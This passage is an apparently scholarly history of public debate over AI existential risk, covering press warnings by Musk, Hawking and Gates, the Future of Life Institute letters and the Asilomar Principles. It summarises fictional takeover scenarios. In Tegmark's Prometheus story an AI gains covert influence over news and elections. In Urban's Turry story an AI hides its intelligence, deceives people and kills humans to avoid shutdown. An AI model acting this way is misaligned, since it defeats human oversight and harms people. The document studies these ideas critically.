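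Thousands of people shared or favourited the first post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Editors changed the post even though it was very short. The Independent's headline, *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, left out "potentially", though the article kept it. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, quoted both posts correctly, but neither post mentions the robots in the title. Raw Story (2014) merged the two posts, which made Musk seem to think it "increasingly probable" that AI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

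On 24 October 2014, an audience member at an MIT aerospace symposium asked Musk about AI. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he answered that if he "were to guess" at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, and then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon". As CSER, the Cambridge centre, quoted him, he compared AI's developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

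Musk's remark about a demon appeared in the headlines, but his call for regulation mostly did not. The title of International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two dangers that Musk had not mentioned in his answer. The Register (2014) misquoted him as saying that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight, which presented his own inclination as a trend among scientists.

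Hawking's best-known remark came in early December, in an interview about the equipment he used to speak. Motor neurone disease had left him unable to talk, and Intel had built him a new system with software that learned to predict his next word. This was a basic form of AI, so the conversation turned to AI in general. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that people, who evolve slowly, could not compete. He also said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. The BBC's opening sentence was broader than the quotation, reporting him as saying that efforts to create thinking machines already "pose a threat to our very existence".

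Gates gave his view on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* records that he ignored the part about encryption. He wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough "to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. A week earlier, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), he had said that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". TechRadar nevertheless titled its report *Scared of robots*.

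The three men's warnings were connected, though by then they looked independent. Gates had pointed to Musk, who had just given $10 million for research on AI safety, and The Fiscal Times (2015) explained that Musk's concerns were based on Bostrom's work. Hawking had signed an article with Russell and Tegmark, who belonged to the same small circle of institutes. Their agreement shows that Bostrom's argument impressed some very able people, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument is right than three independent judgments would have been.

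### Musk and the governors

Musk, who had by then co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI, made his longest statement on 15 July 2017, at a National Governors Association meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk replied that he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned about it, according to e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He also called AI the biggest risk that "we face as a civilization", according to Higgins's *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*.

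Musk wanted governments to act early because he thought people would not react to a danger they could not picture. Until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", he said, the danger would seem too "ethereal". Some reporters treated this remark about public psychology as a forecast. CleanTechnica's *Musk Warns Governors About Homicidal Robots & Other AI Dangers* (2017) reported that he feared murderous robots would roam the world's cities. Rindels, in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, wrote that he worried more about robots killing people than about robots taking jobs.

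Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that Musk was more worried about AI without a body, "in the network", which could start a war with fake news, forged emails and false press releases. In his example, an AI does this to push up the value of defence investments. This is close to Bostrom's argument, since the AI has no hatred of anyone and starts a war because it is an effective means to an ordinary commercial goal.

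Musk also told the governors that companies could not solve the problem alone, because if one firm slowed down to check that its AI was safe, its shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. A regulator, he argued, could make every firm pause at once. John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona pressed him for details, according to SBS News' *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* (2017). Musk said that government first needed to understand the technology better, and once people did, they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be".

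Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected five replies. Oren Etzioni, whom Khatchadourian had also interviewed, called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh thought Musk was alarmist about superintelligence but right about regulation. Walsh wanted to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", citing its biased algorithms and threat to privacy. Martin Ford, who had written a book on automation, accepted the long-term worry but thought the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he did not want the United States to fall behind China.

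Ford also shared Etzioni's view that warnings of takeover distract people from nearer problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested this claim in three online experiments with over 10,000 American and British participants, according to DIZH, a research programme in Zurich. They showed people different accounts of AI's risks. The University of Zurich reported that participants stayed concerned about present harms even after seeing apocalyptic warnings. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract ordinary readers. The complaint is more plausible if it means that the warnings took newspaper space and official attention from other problems, which the experiments did not measure.

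### Robots in the pictures

Galanos observed that newspapers repeatedly illustrated stories about the AI threat with stock images from *The Terminator*. The press was already referring to the film before Musk's warnings. When the Cambridge centre opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, according to *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich's 2023 survey of British press coverage.

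Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has no hostility towards people, and it could do a great deal of harm through a network connection before it needed a body. A picture of an armed metal skeleton suggests instead that the danger comes from a hostile robot. A reader who knew only the picture could reasonably conclude that the remedy was to avoid building armed robots, or that the whole subject was a joke.

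Some of this imagery came from the people giving the warnings. The *Independent* article opened with a film, and Musk had mentioned *The Terminator* in a television interview in June 2014. Musk's demon story explains the control problem fairly well, since its main character is too sure of his precautions. But a demon wants to do harm, so the comparison also gave the machine the malice that Bostrom had tried to keep out of the argument.

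### Measuring the effect on Twitter

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020) is the main attempt to measure how these warnings affected the image of AI. It uses the social amplification of risk, a theory that Roger Kasperson and others proposed in 1988 to explain why some hazards alarm the public much more, or much less, than specialists' estimates would suggest. According to the theory, news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials and friends, each of whom can make the hazard seem more or less serious. The resulting alarm, or lack of it, then has consequences, such as lost trust or new rules, which may be much larger than the original harm.

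Researchers usually apply the theory of risk amplification to an event, such as the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Neri and Cozman applied it to AI, which had no such event. They used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when a significant association between AI and risk appeared. They found that the image of AI risk was mostly of existential risk, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Since no disaster could explain the change, they attributed it to experts who took public positions. They counted new companies and institutes among the later effects, so amplification in their sense is not necessarily bad.

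The dates fit, since Musk's remark about summoning a demon and Hawking's BBC interview both fell in that quarter, while the longer and more careful *Independent* article had appeared two quarters earlier. But *Superintelligence* had also just come out, and in January 2015 Gates answered his Reddit question and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. A quarterly timeline cannot separate the effect of one sentence by Hawking from the effects of these other events.

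Neri and Cozman acknowledged that they also did not reconstruct how the idea spread from one account to the next, which would have required analysing the network of users. Twitter users were not a representative sample of the public, and someone who posts about killer AI may be frightened, bored or joking. A later study, *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025), partly addressed this problem by comparing about 7.5 million posts with questionnaires that roughly 1,000 people answered in 2018 and again in 2021. Neri and Cozman had no survey to compare with their posts. Their study is decent evidence that the warnings changed what Twitter users talked about when they discussed AI and danger, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

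Nerlich found a different date when she searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI together with the phrase "existential risk". There were more than 2,000 in English since 2005, but their number rose markedly only from around 2017. The choice of phrase probably explains much of the difference. Musk said "existential threat" and Hawking spoke of the end of the human race, so her search would have missed many reports of their warnings. Even so, she found that Musk's name came up more often in the British articles from 2015 onwards.

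### Expanding experts

Neri and Cozman called the people behind the change experts, a description Galanos (2019) disputed in *Exploring expanding expertise*. Galanos used "expanding expert" for someone who uses prestige earned in one field to speak with authority in another. Earlier sociologists had mostly asked whether lay people could acquire specialists' knowledge, while Galanos studied people established in cosmology or business who spoke about AI. From a chronology of public statements made between 2014 and 2018, Galanos argued that prestigious outsiders with questionable knowledge of AI established the view of it as an existential threat, and traced their influence into European, British and American policy documents. Because so few AI specialists took part, Galanos recommended bringing them into policymaking.

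The first of these famous texts does not fit the theory well, because Russell, an AI specialist, put his name to the *Independent* article before Musk had posted anything about Bostrom. Many AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's letter the following January. That month Nigel Shadbolt, a British AI specialist, said that researchers in the field were becoming aware of its dangers, and that even unintelligent programs could be an existential risk at sufficient scale. When Etzioni, another AI specialist, wrote that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

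Galanos's claim about prominence is better supported. The article in *The Independent* had an AI researcher among its authors, but the headline named Hawking. *Discover* asked AI researchers for their views, but only after Musk had chosen the subject. For most newspaper readers, the debate consisted of what a famous outsider had said and what specialists thought of it. This had changed by the time of Galanos's later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, because Geoffrey Hinton had become a leading voice on existential risk from inside the field.

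In the lecture, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having little or no knowledge of AI programming. Such knowledge helps in judging how fast the field is moving and what present systems can do, but it helps less in deciding whether people could control a machine much more capable than themselves, since nobody had built one and Bostrom's case on that point was mainly philosophical. Anyone can examine such a case, whoever makes it. Galanos's objection is strongest when readers have only the conclusion and a famous name, because they then have no argument to examine and must decide whether to trust the speaker.

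### What the warnings left out

Bostrom needed several steps to get from intelligent machines to catastrophe. The table shows how much of that reasoning each warning contained.

| Warning | Why AI might surpass people | Why it might harm them | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, May 2014 | No physical law forbids it, and machines could improve themselves | People might be unable to control it | More research |
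| Musk's posts, August 2014 | No reason | No reason | Read Bostrom and be careful |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | No reason | Its makers might be too sure of their control | Perhaps regulation |
| Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | It would redesign itself ever faster | People could not compete | No proposal |
| Gates on Reddit, January 2015 | Progress over a few decades | No reason | No proposal |
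| Musk to the governors, July 2017 | No reason | It might start a war to raise the value of investments | Regulation, and soon |

People can learn from a warning this short that a problem exists and that someone they respect takes it seriously. It can also lead them to a fuller account, as Musk's first post did by naming Bostrom's book. Most of these warnings left out the link between intelligence and harm, which the book based on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Without those two claims, it is unclear why a very intelligent machine would be more dangerous than a very intelligent person.

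Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them, though he expected it to help. This was a fair reply to Hawking's warning, but it didn't answer Bostrom, who had given reasons to expect that such a machine would destroy people.

The speakers' uncertainty was also easy to overlook. They said "could", "potentially" and "if I were to guess", and none of them gave a probability for the danger.

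Lack of space does not fully explain the missing step, because Hawking himself gave a better version in two sentences. Nerlich's survey found British newspapers quoting it by 2017: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, he said, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. This directly corrects the Terminator pictures. Hawking used the line about malice again in his last book, published in October 2018, seven months after his death. The same book says that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which is much closer to the films. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) includes both passages.

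## The Future of Life Institute: open letters, the Asilomar Principles and Life 3.0

The press warnings of 2014 did not show how many AI researchers shared the worry. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's volunteer organisation, set out to get those researchers on record together. Over the next three years it held two private meetings, organised two open letters and published a list of principles, and Tegmark wrote a popular book on the subject.

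### The Puerto Rico meeting

The first meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Conn's review of the institute's year, *2015* (2015), put attendance at about 80. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included DeepMind's three founders and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. It also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came, as did Robin Hanson, who thought their picture of a sudden takeover was wrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

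The programme covered economics, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the intelligence explosion. Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", but the participants did not settle that question. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports that in a poll of the AI researchers there, the median guess for when human-level AI would become at least 50 per cent likely was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more.

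SuperSummary, a study-guide publisher, quotes Tegmark as saying that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research projects. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing a podcast interview with him, traced the meeting to his New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them.

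Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI and its director by that summer, arrived expecting to have to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he instead met a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead. He called the meeting the turning point, and recalled that a year earlier fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment. Soares was writing to MIRI's supporters the day before a fundraising drive, so he had reason to describe the meeting favorably. But almost all the participants had signed an open letter by the end, so there was some agreement among them.

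### A letter that both sides could sign

The organisers circulated the letter at the meeting, according to a participant's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015). The published version, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. Most of it describes AI's progress and benefits, which might include the end of disease and poverty. It then recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The four paragraphs do not contain the words "risk" or "superintelligence", and their strongest hint of danger is a mention of "potential pitfalls".

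Hardly anyone who builds AI could object to this. Robustness matters both to an engineer whose self-driving car misreads road signs in the snow and to someone who expects a superintelligence to dismantle the Earth. Yudkowsky signed the letter, as did Oren Etzioni, who later argued that superintelligence was no threat. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, also signed it.

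The letter also proposed little that AI's leaders had not already accepted. Horvitz and Selman's panel had doubted the intelligence explosion in 2009 but favoured more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so the two could sign in 2015 without changing their minds. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that researchers had adopted Bostrom's view. They are better evidence that safety had become respectable enough as a research topic for a prominent scientist to endorse it alongside Yudkowsky.

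### The research priorities

The substance was in a longer document that the institute attached to the letter. Two of the institute's researchers, Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, contributed much of the first draft, and participants in the meeting commented on it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the document under their names, with the same title as the letter.

The document begins with near-term problems. Economists could forecast which jobs machines would take and in what order, and study how to help the people who lost them. Lawyers could work out who is liable when an autonomous car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, the document warns, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also covers privacy and whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war.

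For computer scientists, Russell and his co-authors divided the work into four areas:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, meaning whether it provably meets its specification.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification can still do harm.
- Security is protection against deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a faulty system once it is running.

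Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even when the proof is correct, φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may not be what anyone wanted. The second problem is one of validity. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. No further proof would catch the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

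The long-term part applies the same four headings to much more capable machines. Verification gets harder if a system rewrites itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a powerful formal system from proving, in the obvious way, that another like it is reliable. Validity becomes the problem of giving a machine human values, perhaps by having it infer them from what people do. Security also includes "containers" for systems that might misbehave. The section on control cites Bostrom's argument that a machine with a goal has reason to preserve itself, and recommends research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them or switch them off.

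Bostrom's argument appears only after several pages on crash liability and software bugs, under headings familiar to any software engineer. This arrangement makes controlling a superintelligence look like a harder version of ordinary engineering. People disputed whether it was. Engineers can usually release a faulty program, watch it fail and repair it, but Bostrom feared that there would be no chance to repair a superintelligence after its first serious failure.

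The authors justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a modest investment in safety research likewise makes sense if the chance of building such machines is merely "non-negligible". They thought few researchers would confidently put that chance at zero. They also rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

### Signatures and headlines

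On 11 January 2015, the Cambridge centre CSER reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the letter had over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. On 18 January, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave a count of more than 4,000 in *Artificial intelligence research call*. *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter with nearly 7,000 signatures, and Russell and his co-authors gave a figure of over 8,000 in February 2016. The institute's page now shows 11,251 and is dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter came out.

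The letter's authority came from its first few dozen signatories. The later signature totals are less informative than the first because anyone could sign. The magazine's editor noted that signatories described themselves as film-makers, philosophers, health-care professionals and students, among many other things.

Hawking and Musk were among the signatories, which helped get the letter into the news. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed more than a dozen outlets that had covered it, including the *Financial Times* and the BBC. The BBC reported in its headline that experts were pledging to rein in AI research, but the letter contains no such pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter but regretted that few of the media's accounts so far had been serious.

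The institute later complained about this kind of coverage. Its list of myths gives a typical headline, "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", and describes the picture that usually went with it, an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The famous names on the letter brought it readers, but they were probably also part of the reason it was misread. Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could end the human race, so a reporter who saw his signature on a call for interdisciplinary research already had a more dramatic story to write.

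### The first grants

Musk told the meeting on its last day that he would give the institute $10 million for research grants, and announced the gift publicly on 15 January. Soares wrote that Musk had been impressed by how fast AI researchers were turning to the alignment problem. Applications opened a week after the announcement, and nearly 300 arrived. On 1 July the institute named 37 teams to share $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker.

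The grants varied widely in size. Bostrom received $1.5 million of Musk's donation for a new centre on the strategic and geopolitical problems of powerful AI, while the other teams received an average of about $150,000 each. MIRI received $300,000. Much of the rest went to established academics. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that could explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, worked on systems that detect unfamiliar inputs. Other teams studied how machines could learn preferences by observing people, how to keep weapons under human control, and how to manage AI's effects on the economy.

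The grants were the clearest effect of the Puerto Rico meeting, because they paid for research. The letter's own contribution is harder to judge. Musk was already worried about AI and might have given the money anyway, but without the meeting he would have had no list of projects to fund and no large group of mainstream researchers who had just signed the letter. The grants were also small compared with what companies were spending to make AI more capable.

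### The letter on autonomous weapons

The institute's second letter was much more specific. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it in late July 2015 at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. According to Asaro's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, it called for an international ban on offensive weapons that could choose and fire at targets without meaningful human control. The Irish Times' *A very serious issue lies behind the ‘killer robots’ mockery* gave armed quadcopters as an example.

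Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from other people at the launch. By the end of the year the totals had passed 3,000 and 17,000. Etzioni, LeCun, Norvig and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed this letter too, so a clear demand did not put off the leaders of the field. However, the demand was on governments, and most of the signatories did not make weapons.

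The letter also made a specific proposal, which Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) thanked him for arguing publicly and announced a reply written with Russell and Walsh. Diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but they had not agreed on a ban by the end of 2018. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* treats the letter as one of several signs that the subject was becoming prominent in 2015.

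This letter worsened the institute's problem with pictures of robots. The institute kept explaining that superintelligence needs no body, but these weapons are armed robots, and readers now saw Hawking, Musk and the institute warning about both. In 2017 the institute worked with Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people. By 2022 the film had over a million views.

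In August 2017 Musk and 115 other company founders and researchers wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release. The Cipher Brief found that many news outlets had also presented the letter as a call for a treaty, which a careful reading did not support.

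### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. CSER (2017) described it as the sequel to Puerto Rico, and all three of CSER's founders took part. This time the organisers wanted the participants to produce the text themselves. They gathered recommendations from existing reports on AI and society, condensed them into a draft list and asked participants to comment on it in advance. At the meeting, small groups debated and rewrote the items. Everyone then voted, and the organisers kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

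Twenty-three principles survived. The first five are about research, and include a request that teams cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Thirteen more cover ethics and values, such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity. The last five deal with the long term:

- People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves care and resources to match.
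- Efforts to reduce AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, should be in proportion to their expected impact.
- Systems that improve or copy themselves, in ways that could rapidly make them better or more numerous, need strict safety and control measures.
- Superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

Musk, Hawking, Hassabis and LeCun endorsed the list, along with OpenAI's Sam Altman and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers.

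Requiring 90 per cent agreement on each principle made the result look authoritative, but it also let a small minority of attendees block any principle they disliked. The wording reflects this. The principle on existential risk calls for efforts in proportion to the "expected impact", which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A researcher who thinks the probability of extinction is practically zero can therefore accept the principle and do practically nothing about the risk. The first of the five principles on longer-term issues is only a caution against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities.

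The Asilomar Principles mention existential risk, self-improving machines and superintelligence, none of which appeared in the 2015 open letter. Several of the same leading researchers signed both documents. In two years, they had at least become more willing to discuss these subjects in public.

### Life 3.0

Tegmark brought the same approach to general readers in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark (2017)), which became a best-seller. The title refers to the last of three stages of life. Bacteria, in the first stage, can change only by evolving. People, in the second, can also learn, which amounts to rewriting their own software. Life 3.0 could also redesign its body.

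*Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company that has built an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus is mediocre at most things but extremely good at programming AI systems. The team starts it at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, with a copy of much of the web but no internet connection. It has redesigned itself once by ten and is on version 10.0 by nightfall. The team sets it to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earns 9 per cent an hour, enough to double the money every eight hours. The team has to cap its earnings at about a million dollars a day to avoid attracting attention.

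They consider selling computer games next, but a security specialist talks them out of it because games run on customers' computers, and code written by Prometheus might escape from there. Films don't carry that risk, so the team launches a media company, and within three months its animated series are earning over $100 million a day. Front companies then sell Prometheus's inventions. Free news channels win viewers' trust and then, about two years after Prometheus started, begin to change their opinions. Voters elect the candidates Prometheus has picked, and an alliance of the team's companies effectively becomes a world government. Most people are better off, though almost nobody knows who is in charge.

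In this story, Prometheus does as it is told, and its owners take over the world. The story is therefore about misuse, or at least concentrated power, and Tegmark leaves readers to decide whether they would mind. A later chapter considers how Prometheus might break out. The story shows well how a machine without a body could gain power through money and persuasion. It is much weaker on the step that Hanson and Grace had doubted, because Tegmark simply has Prometheus improve itself all day without obstacles while no other company comes close.

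The first chapter also corrects common misconceptions, and the institute put nearly the same list online. One myth is that superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century, and another is that it certainly won't. A third is that only people who know little about AI worry about it. The audience in Puerto Rico laughed when Russell mentioned that one. Other myths are that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious, evil or housed in a robot. To show that harm doesn't require malice, the institute gives the example of people who build a hydroelectric dam and flood an anthill, though they don't hate ants. To the objection that machines can't have goals, the institute replies that this would not reassure someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile.

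Bostrom concentrated on catastrophe, but Tegmark laid out twelve possible outcomes. In four, nobody builds a superintelligence, because people have created an egalitarian utopia without one, set up a surveillance state to prevent it, returned to a simpler way of life, or destroyed themselves first. In two, machines replace humanity, as conquerors or as descendants whom people are proud of. In five, people live alongside superintelligence or under its care, in worlds that range from a utopia based on property rights to one where people are kept like zoo animals. People keep a superintelligence under their control only in the outcome Tegmark calls "Enslaved God", and he thought that control might be wrong if the machine were conscious.

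Tegmark (2017) defended this variety in an essay for American public radio. He argued that he would think little of a student's career planning if she could imagine her future only in a cancer ward or in jail, yet nearly all films and novels about the future are like that. He wanted readers to choose a destination first. This approach is friendlier than Bostrom's and probably reached people whom a book about extinction would have put off. But choosing a favourite among the twelve futures doesn't show readers how to reach it, and if the control problem is as hard as Bostrom thought, people may not be able to decide which future they get.

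### What a signature was worth

The obvious criticism is that neither the January 2015 letter nor the Asilomar Principles bound anyone, and the Principles included no way to check whether anyone followed them. A company could endorse cooperation on safety while still racing its competitors. Critics could add that the organisers got so many names by choosing words that committed people to very little.

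The organisers would not have denied the second point. The institute's list of myths repeats the comparison with home insurance to argue that people "don't need to be convinced that risks are high" to support a modest amount of research. On this view, the broad wording was honest because it described exactly what the signatories agreed on, and anyone who wanted more detail could find it in the priorities document. This is a convincing defence of the 2015 letter, since the organisers wanted researchers to start work and some did. It is much weaker for the Asilomar Principles, because several of them concern how companies should behave, and a company has to give something up to follow those.

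In March 2023 the institute asked for more, calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter collected over 50,000 signatures in under two months, but no leading company announced a pause. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37. Very few had signed because they expected a pause, and most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that people sign a letter for the effect they think it will have, and that precise wording does not guarantee agreement any more than vague wording does.

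In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described the early signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. The institute's page now shows 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter received. Hassabis and LeCun signed the 2015 letter, which called only for research, but neither signed the later calls for a pause and a ban.

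## Wait But Why and other introductions for lay readers

In January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico meeting, Tim Urban published a two-part series called "The AI Revolution" on Wait But Why, his blog of long, humorous explanations illustrated with stick figures. By the time Tegmark's book came out in 2017, the series had explained AI risk to a great many general readers.

Urban was not an AI researcher. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), he said his knowledge of a subject usually started at two or three out of ten. He read until he reached five or six, then led readers through the same process with more pictures and more fun. Someone at six can explain a subject vividly but may not be able to tell when a source is wrong.

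### From a time machine to superintelligence

The first part, which Gizmodo republished, begins with a time traveller bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, because someone from 1500 would not be surprised enough. The person from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban called each of these intervals a Die Progress Unit. They had shrunk from more than 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred, so he thought the next might take only a couple of decades.

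Urban's joke unit illustrates Ray Kurzweil's argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology advances at least exponentially and that most forecasters ignore this. The unit makes the idea easy to grasp, but it measures only how surprised Urban imagines people would be.

He then sorted AI into three levels: "artificial narrow intelligence", such as a spam filter; AGI; and "artificial superintelligence", which he said ranges from slightly smarter than a person to trillions of times smarter.

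Urban wrote that reaching AGI would require enough computing power and a way to make it intelligent. Kurzweil had put the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By Urban's figures, $1,000 bought a thousandth of that capacity in 2015 and would buy all of it by 2025. He cited Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every two years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take twenty years and arrive in 2035. His figures for earlier decades imply a doubling every year.

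Tim Urban described three strategies for making a computer intelligent: copying the brain, imitating evolution, or building a computer that does AI research on itself. He used Bostrom's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein to argue that a machine would pass through the human range almost at once. In his example, a system reaches the level of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human, though he gave no scale for measuring this.

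### Immortality, extinction and Turry

In the second part, Wait But Why (2015) compares every species to someone wobbling along a balance beam. Nearly all the species that ever lived have fallen off on the side of extinction. Urban took from Bostrom the ideas that a species can also fall off the other side and become permanently safe from extinction, and that superintelligence would probably knock humanity off one side or the other.

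Urban drew most of his optimistic material from Kurzweil, who expected AGI by 2029 and a transformed world by 2045, with tiny robots in the blood that repair cells and reverse ageing, and eventually bodies with no biological parts. Most of the pessimistic material, including orthogonality, takeoff and the singleton, came from Bostrom. Combining the two made the series more personal than *Superintelligence*. Urban admitted that he wanted everyone to be extremely careful until he remembered that delay might mean dying just before someone cured death.

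Tim Urban explained the danger with a story about Turry, a robot arm at a 15-person company called Robotica. Turry writes "We love our customers" on notes and compares each one with samples of handwriting. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as possible, and to keep improving. One day it asks for examples of casual English. The engineers know that their competitors are close behind, so they break a safety rule that all AI companies follow and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death. Turry then converts the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself, and sends out probes to write notes elsewhere.

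Urban went back over the story using Bostrom's terms. Turry was already superintelligent when it made its request, and it had been hiding its intelligence so that nobody would take precautions. During its hour online, it tricked hundreds of people into doing small parts of its plan, such as delivering DNA to laboratories that would begin building self-replicating nanobots. It killed people because they could have switched it off or changed its goal, and because it could use their atoms. Urban compared the killing to a haircut, since people don't hate the hair they cut.

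Urban's story about Turry moves the paperclip maximiser into an office, where the engineers have ordinary commercial reasons for what they do. This helps a reader see how competent people might make the mistake. But like Tegmark's later story about Prometheus, Urban's barely explains how the machine improves so fast. He wrote only that the engineers had tried something "a bit new and innovative" with the code that let Turry improve itself.

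### Who read it

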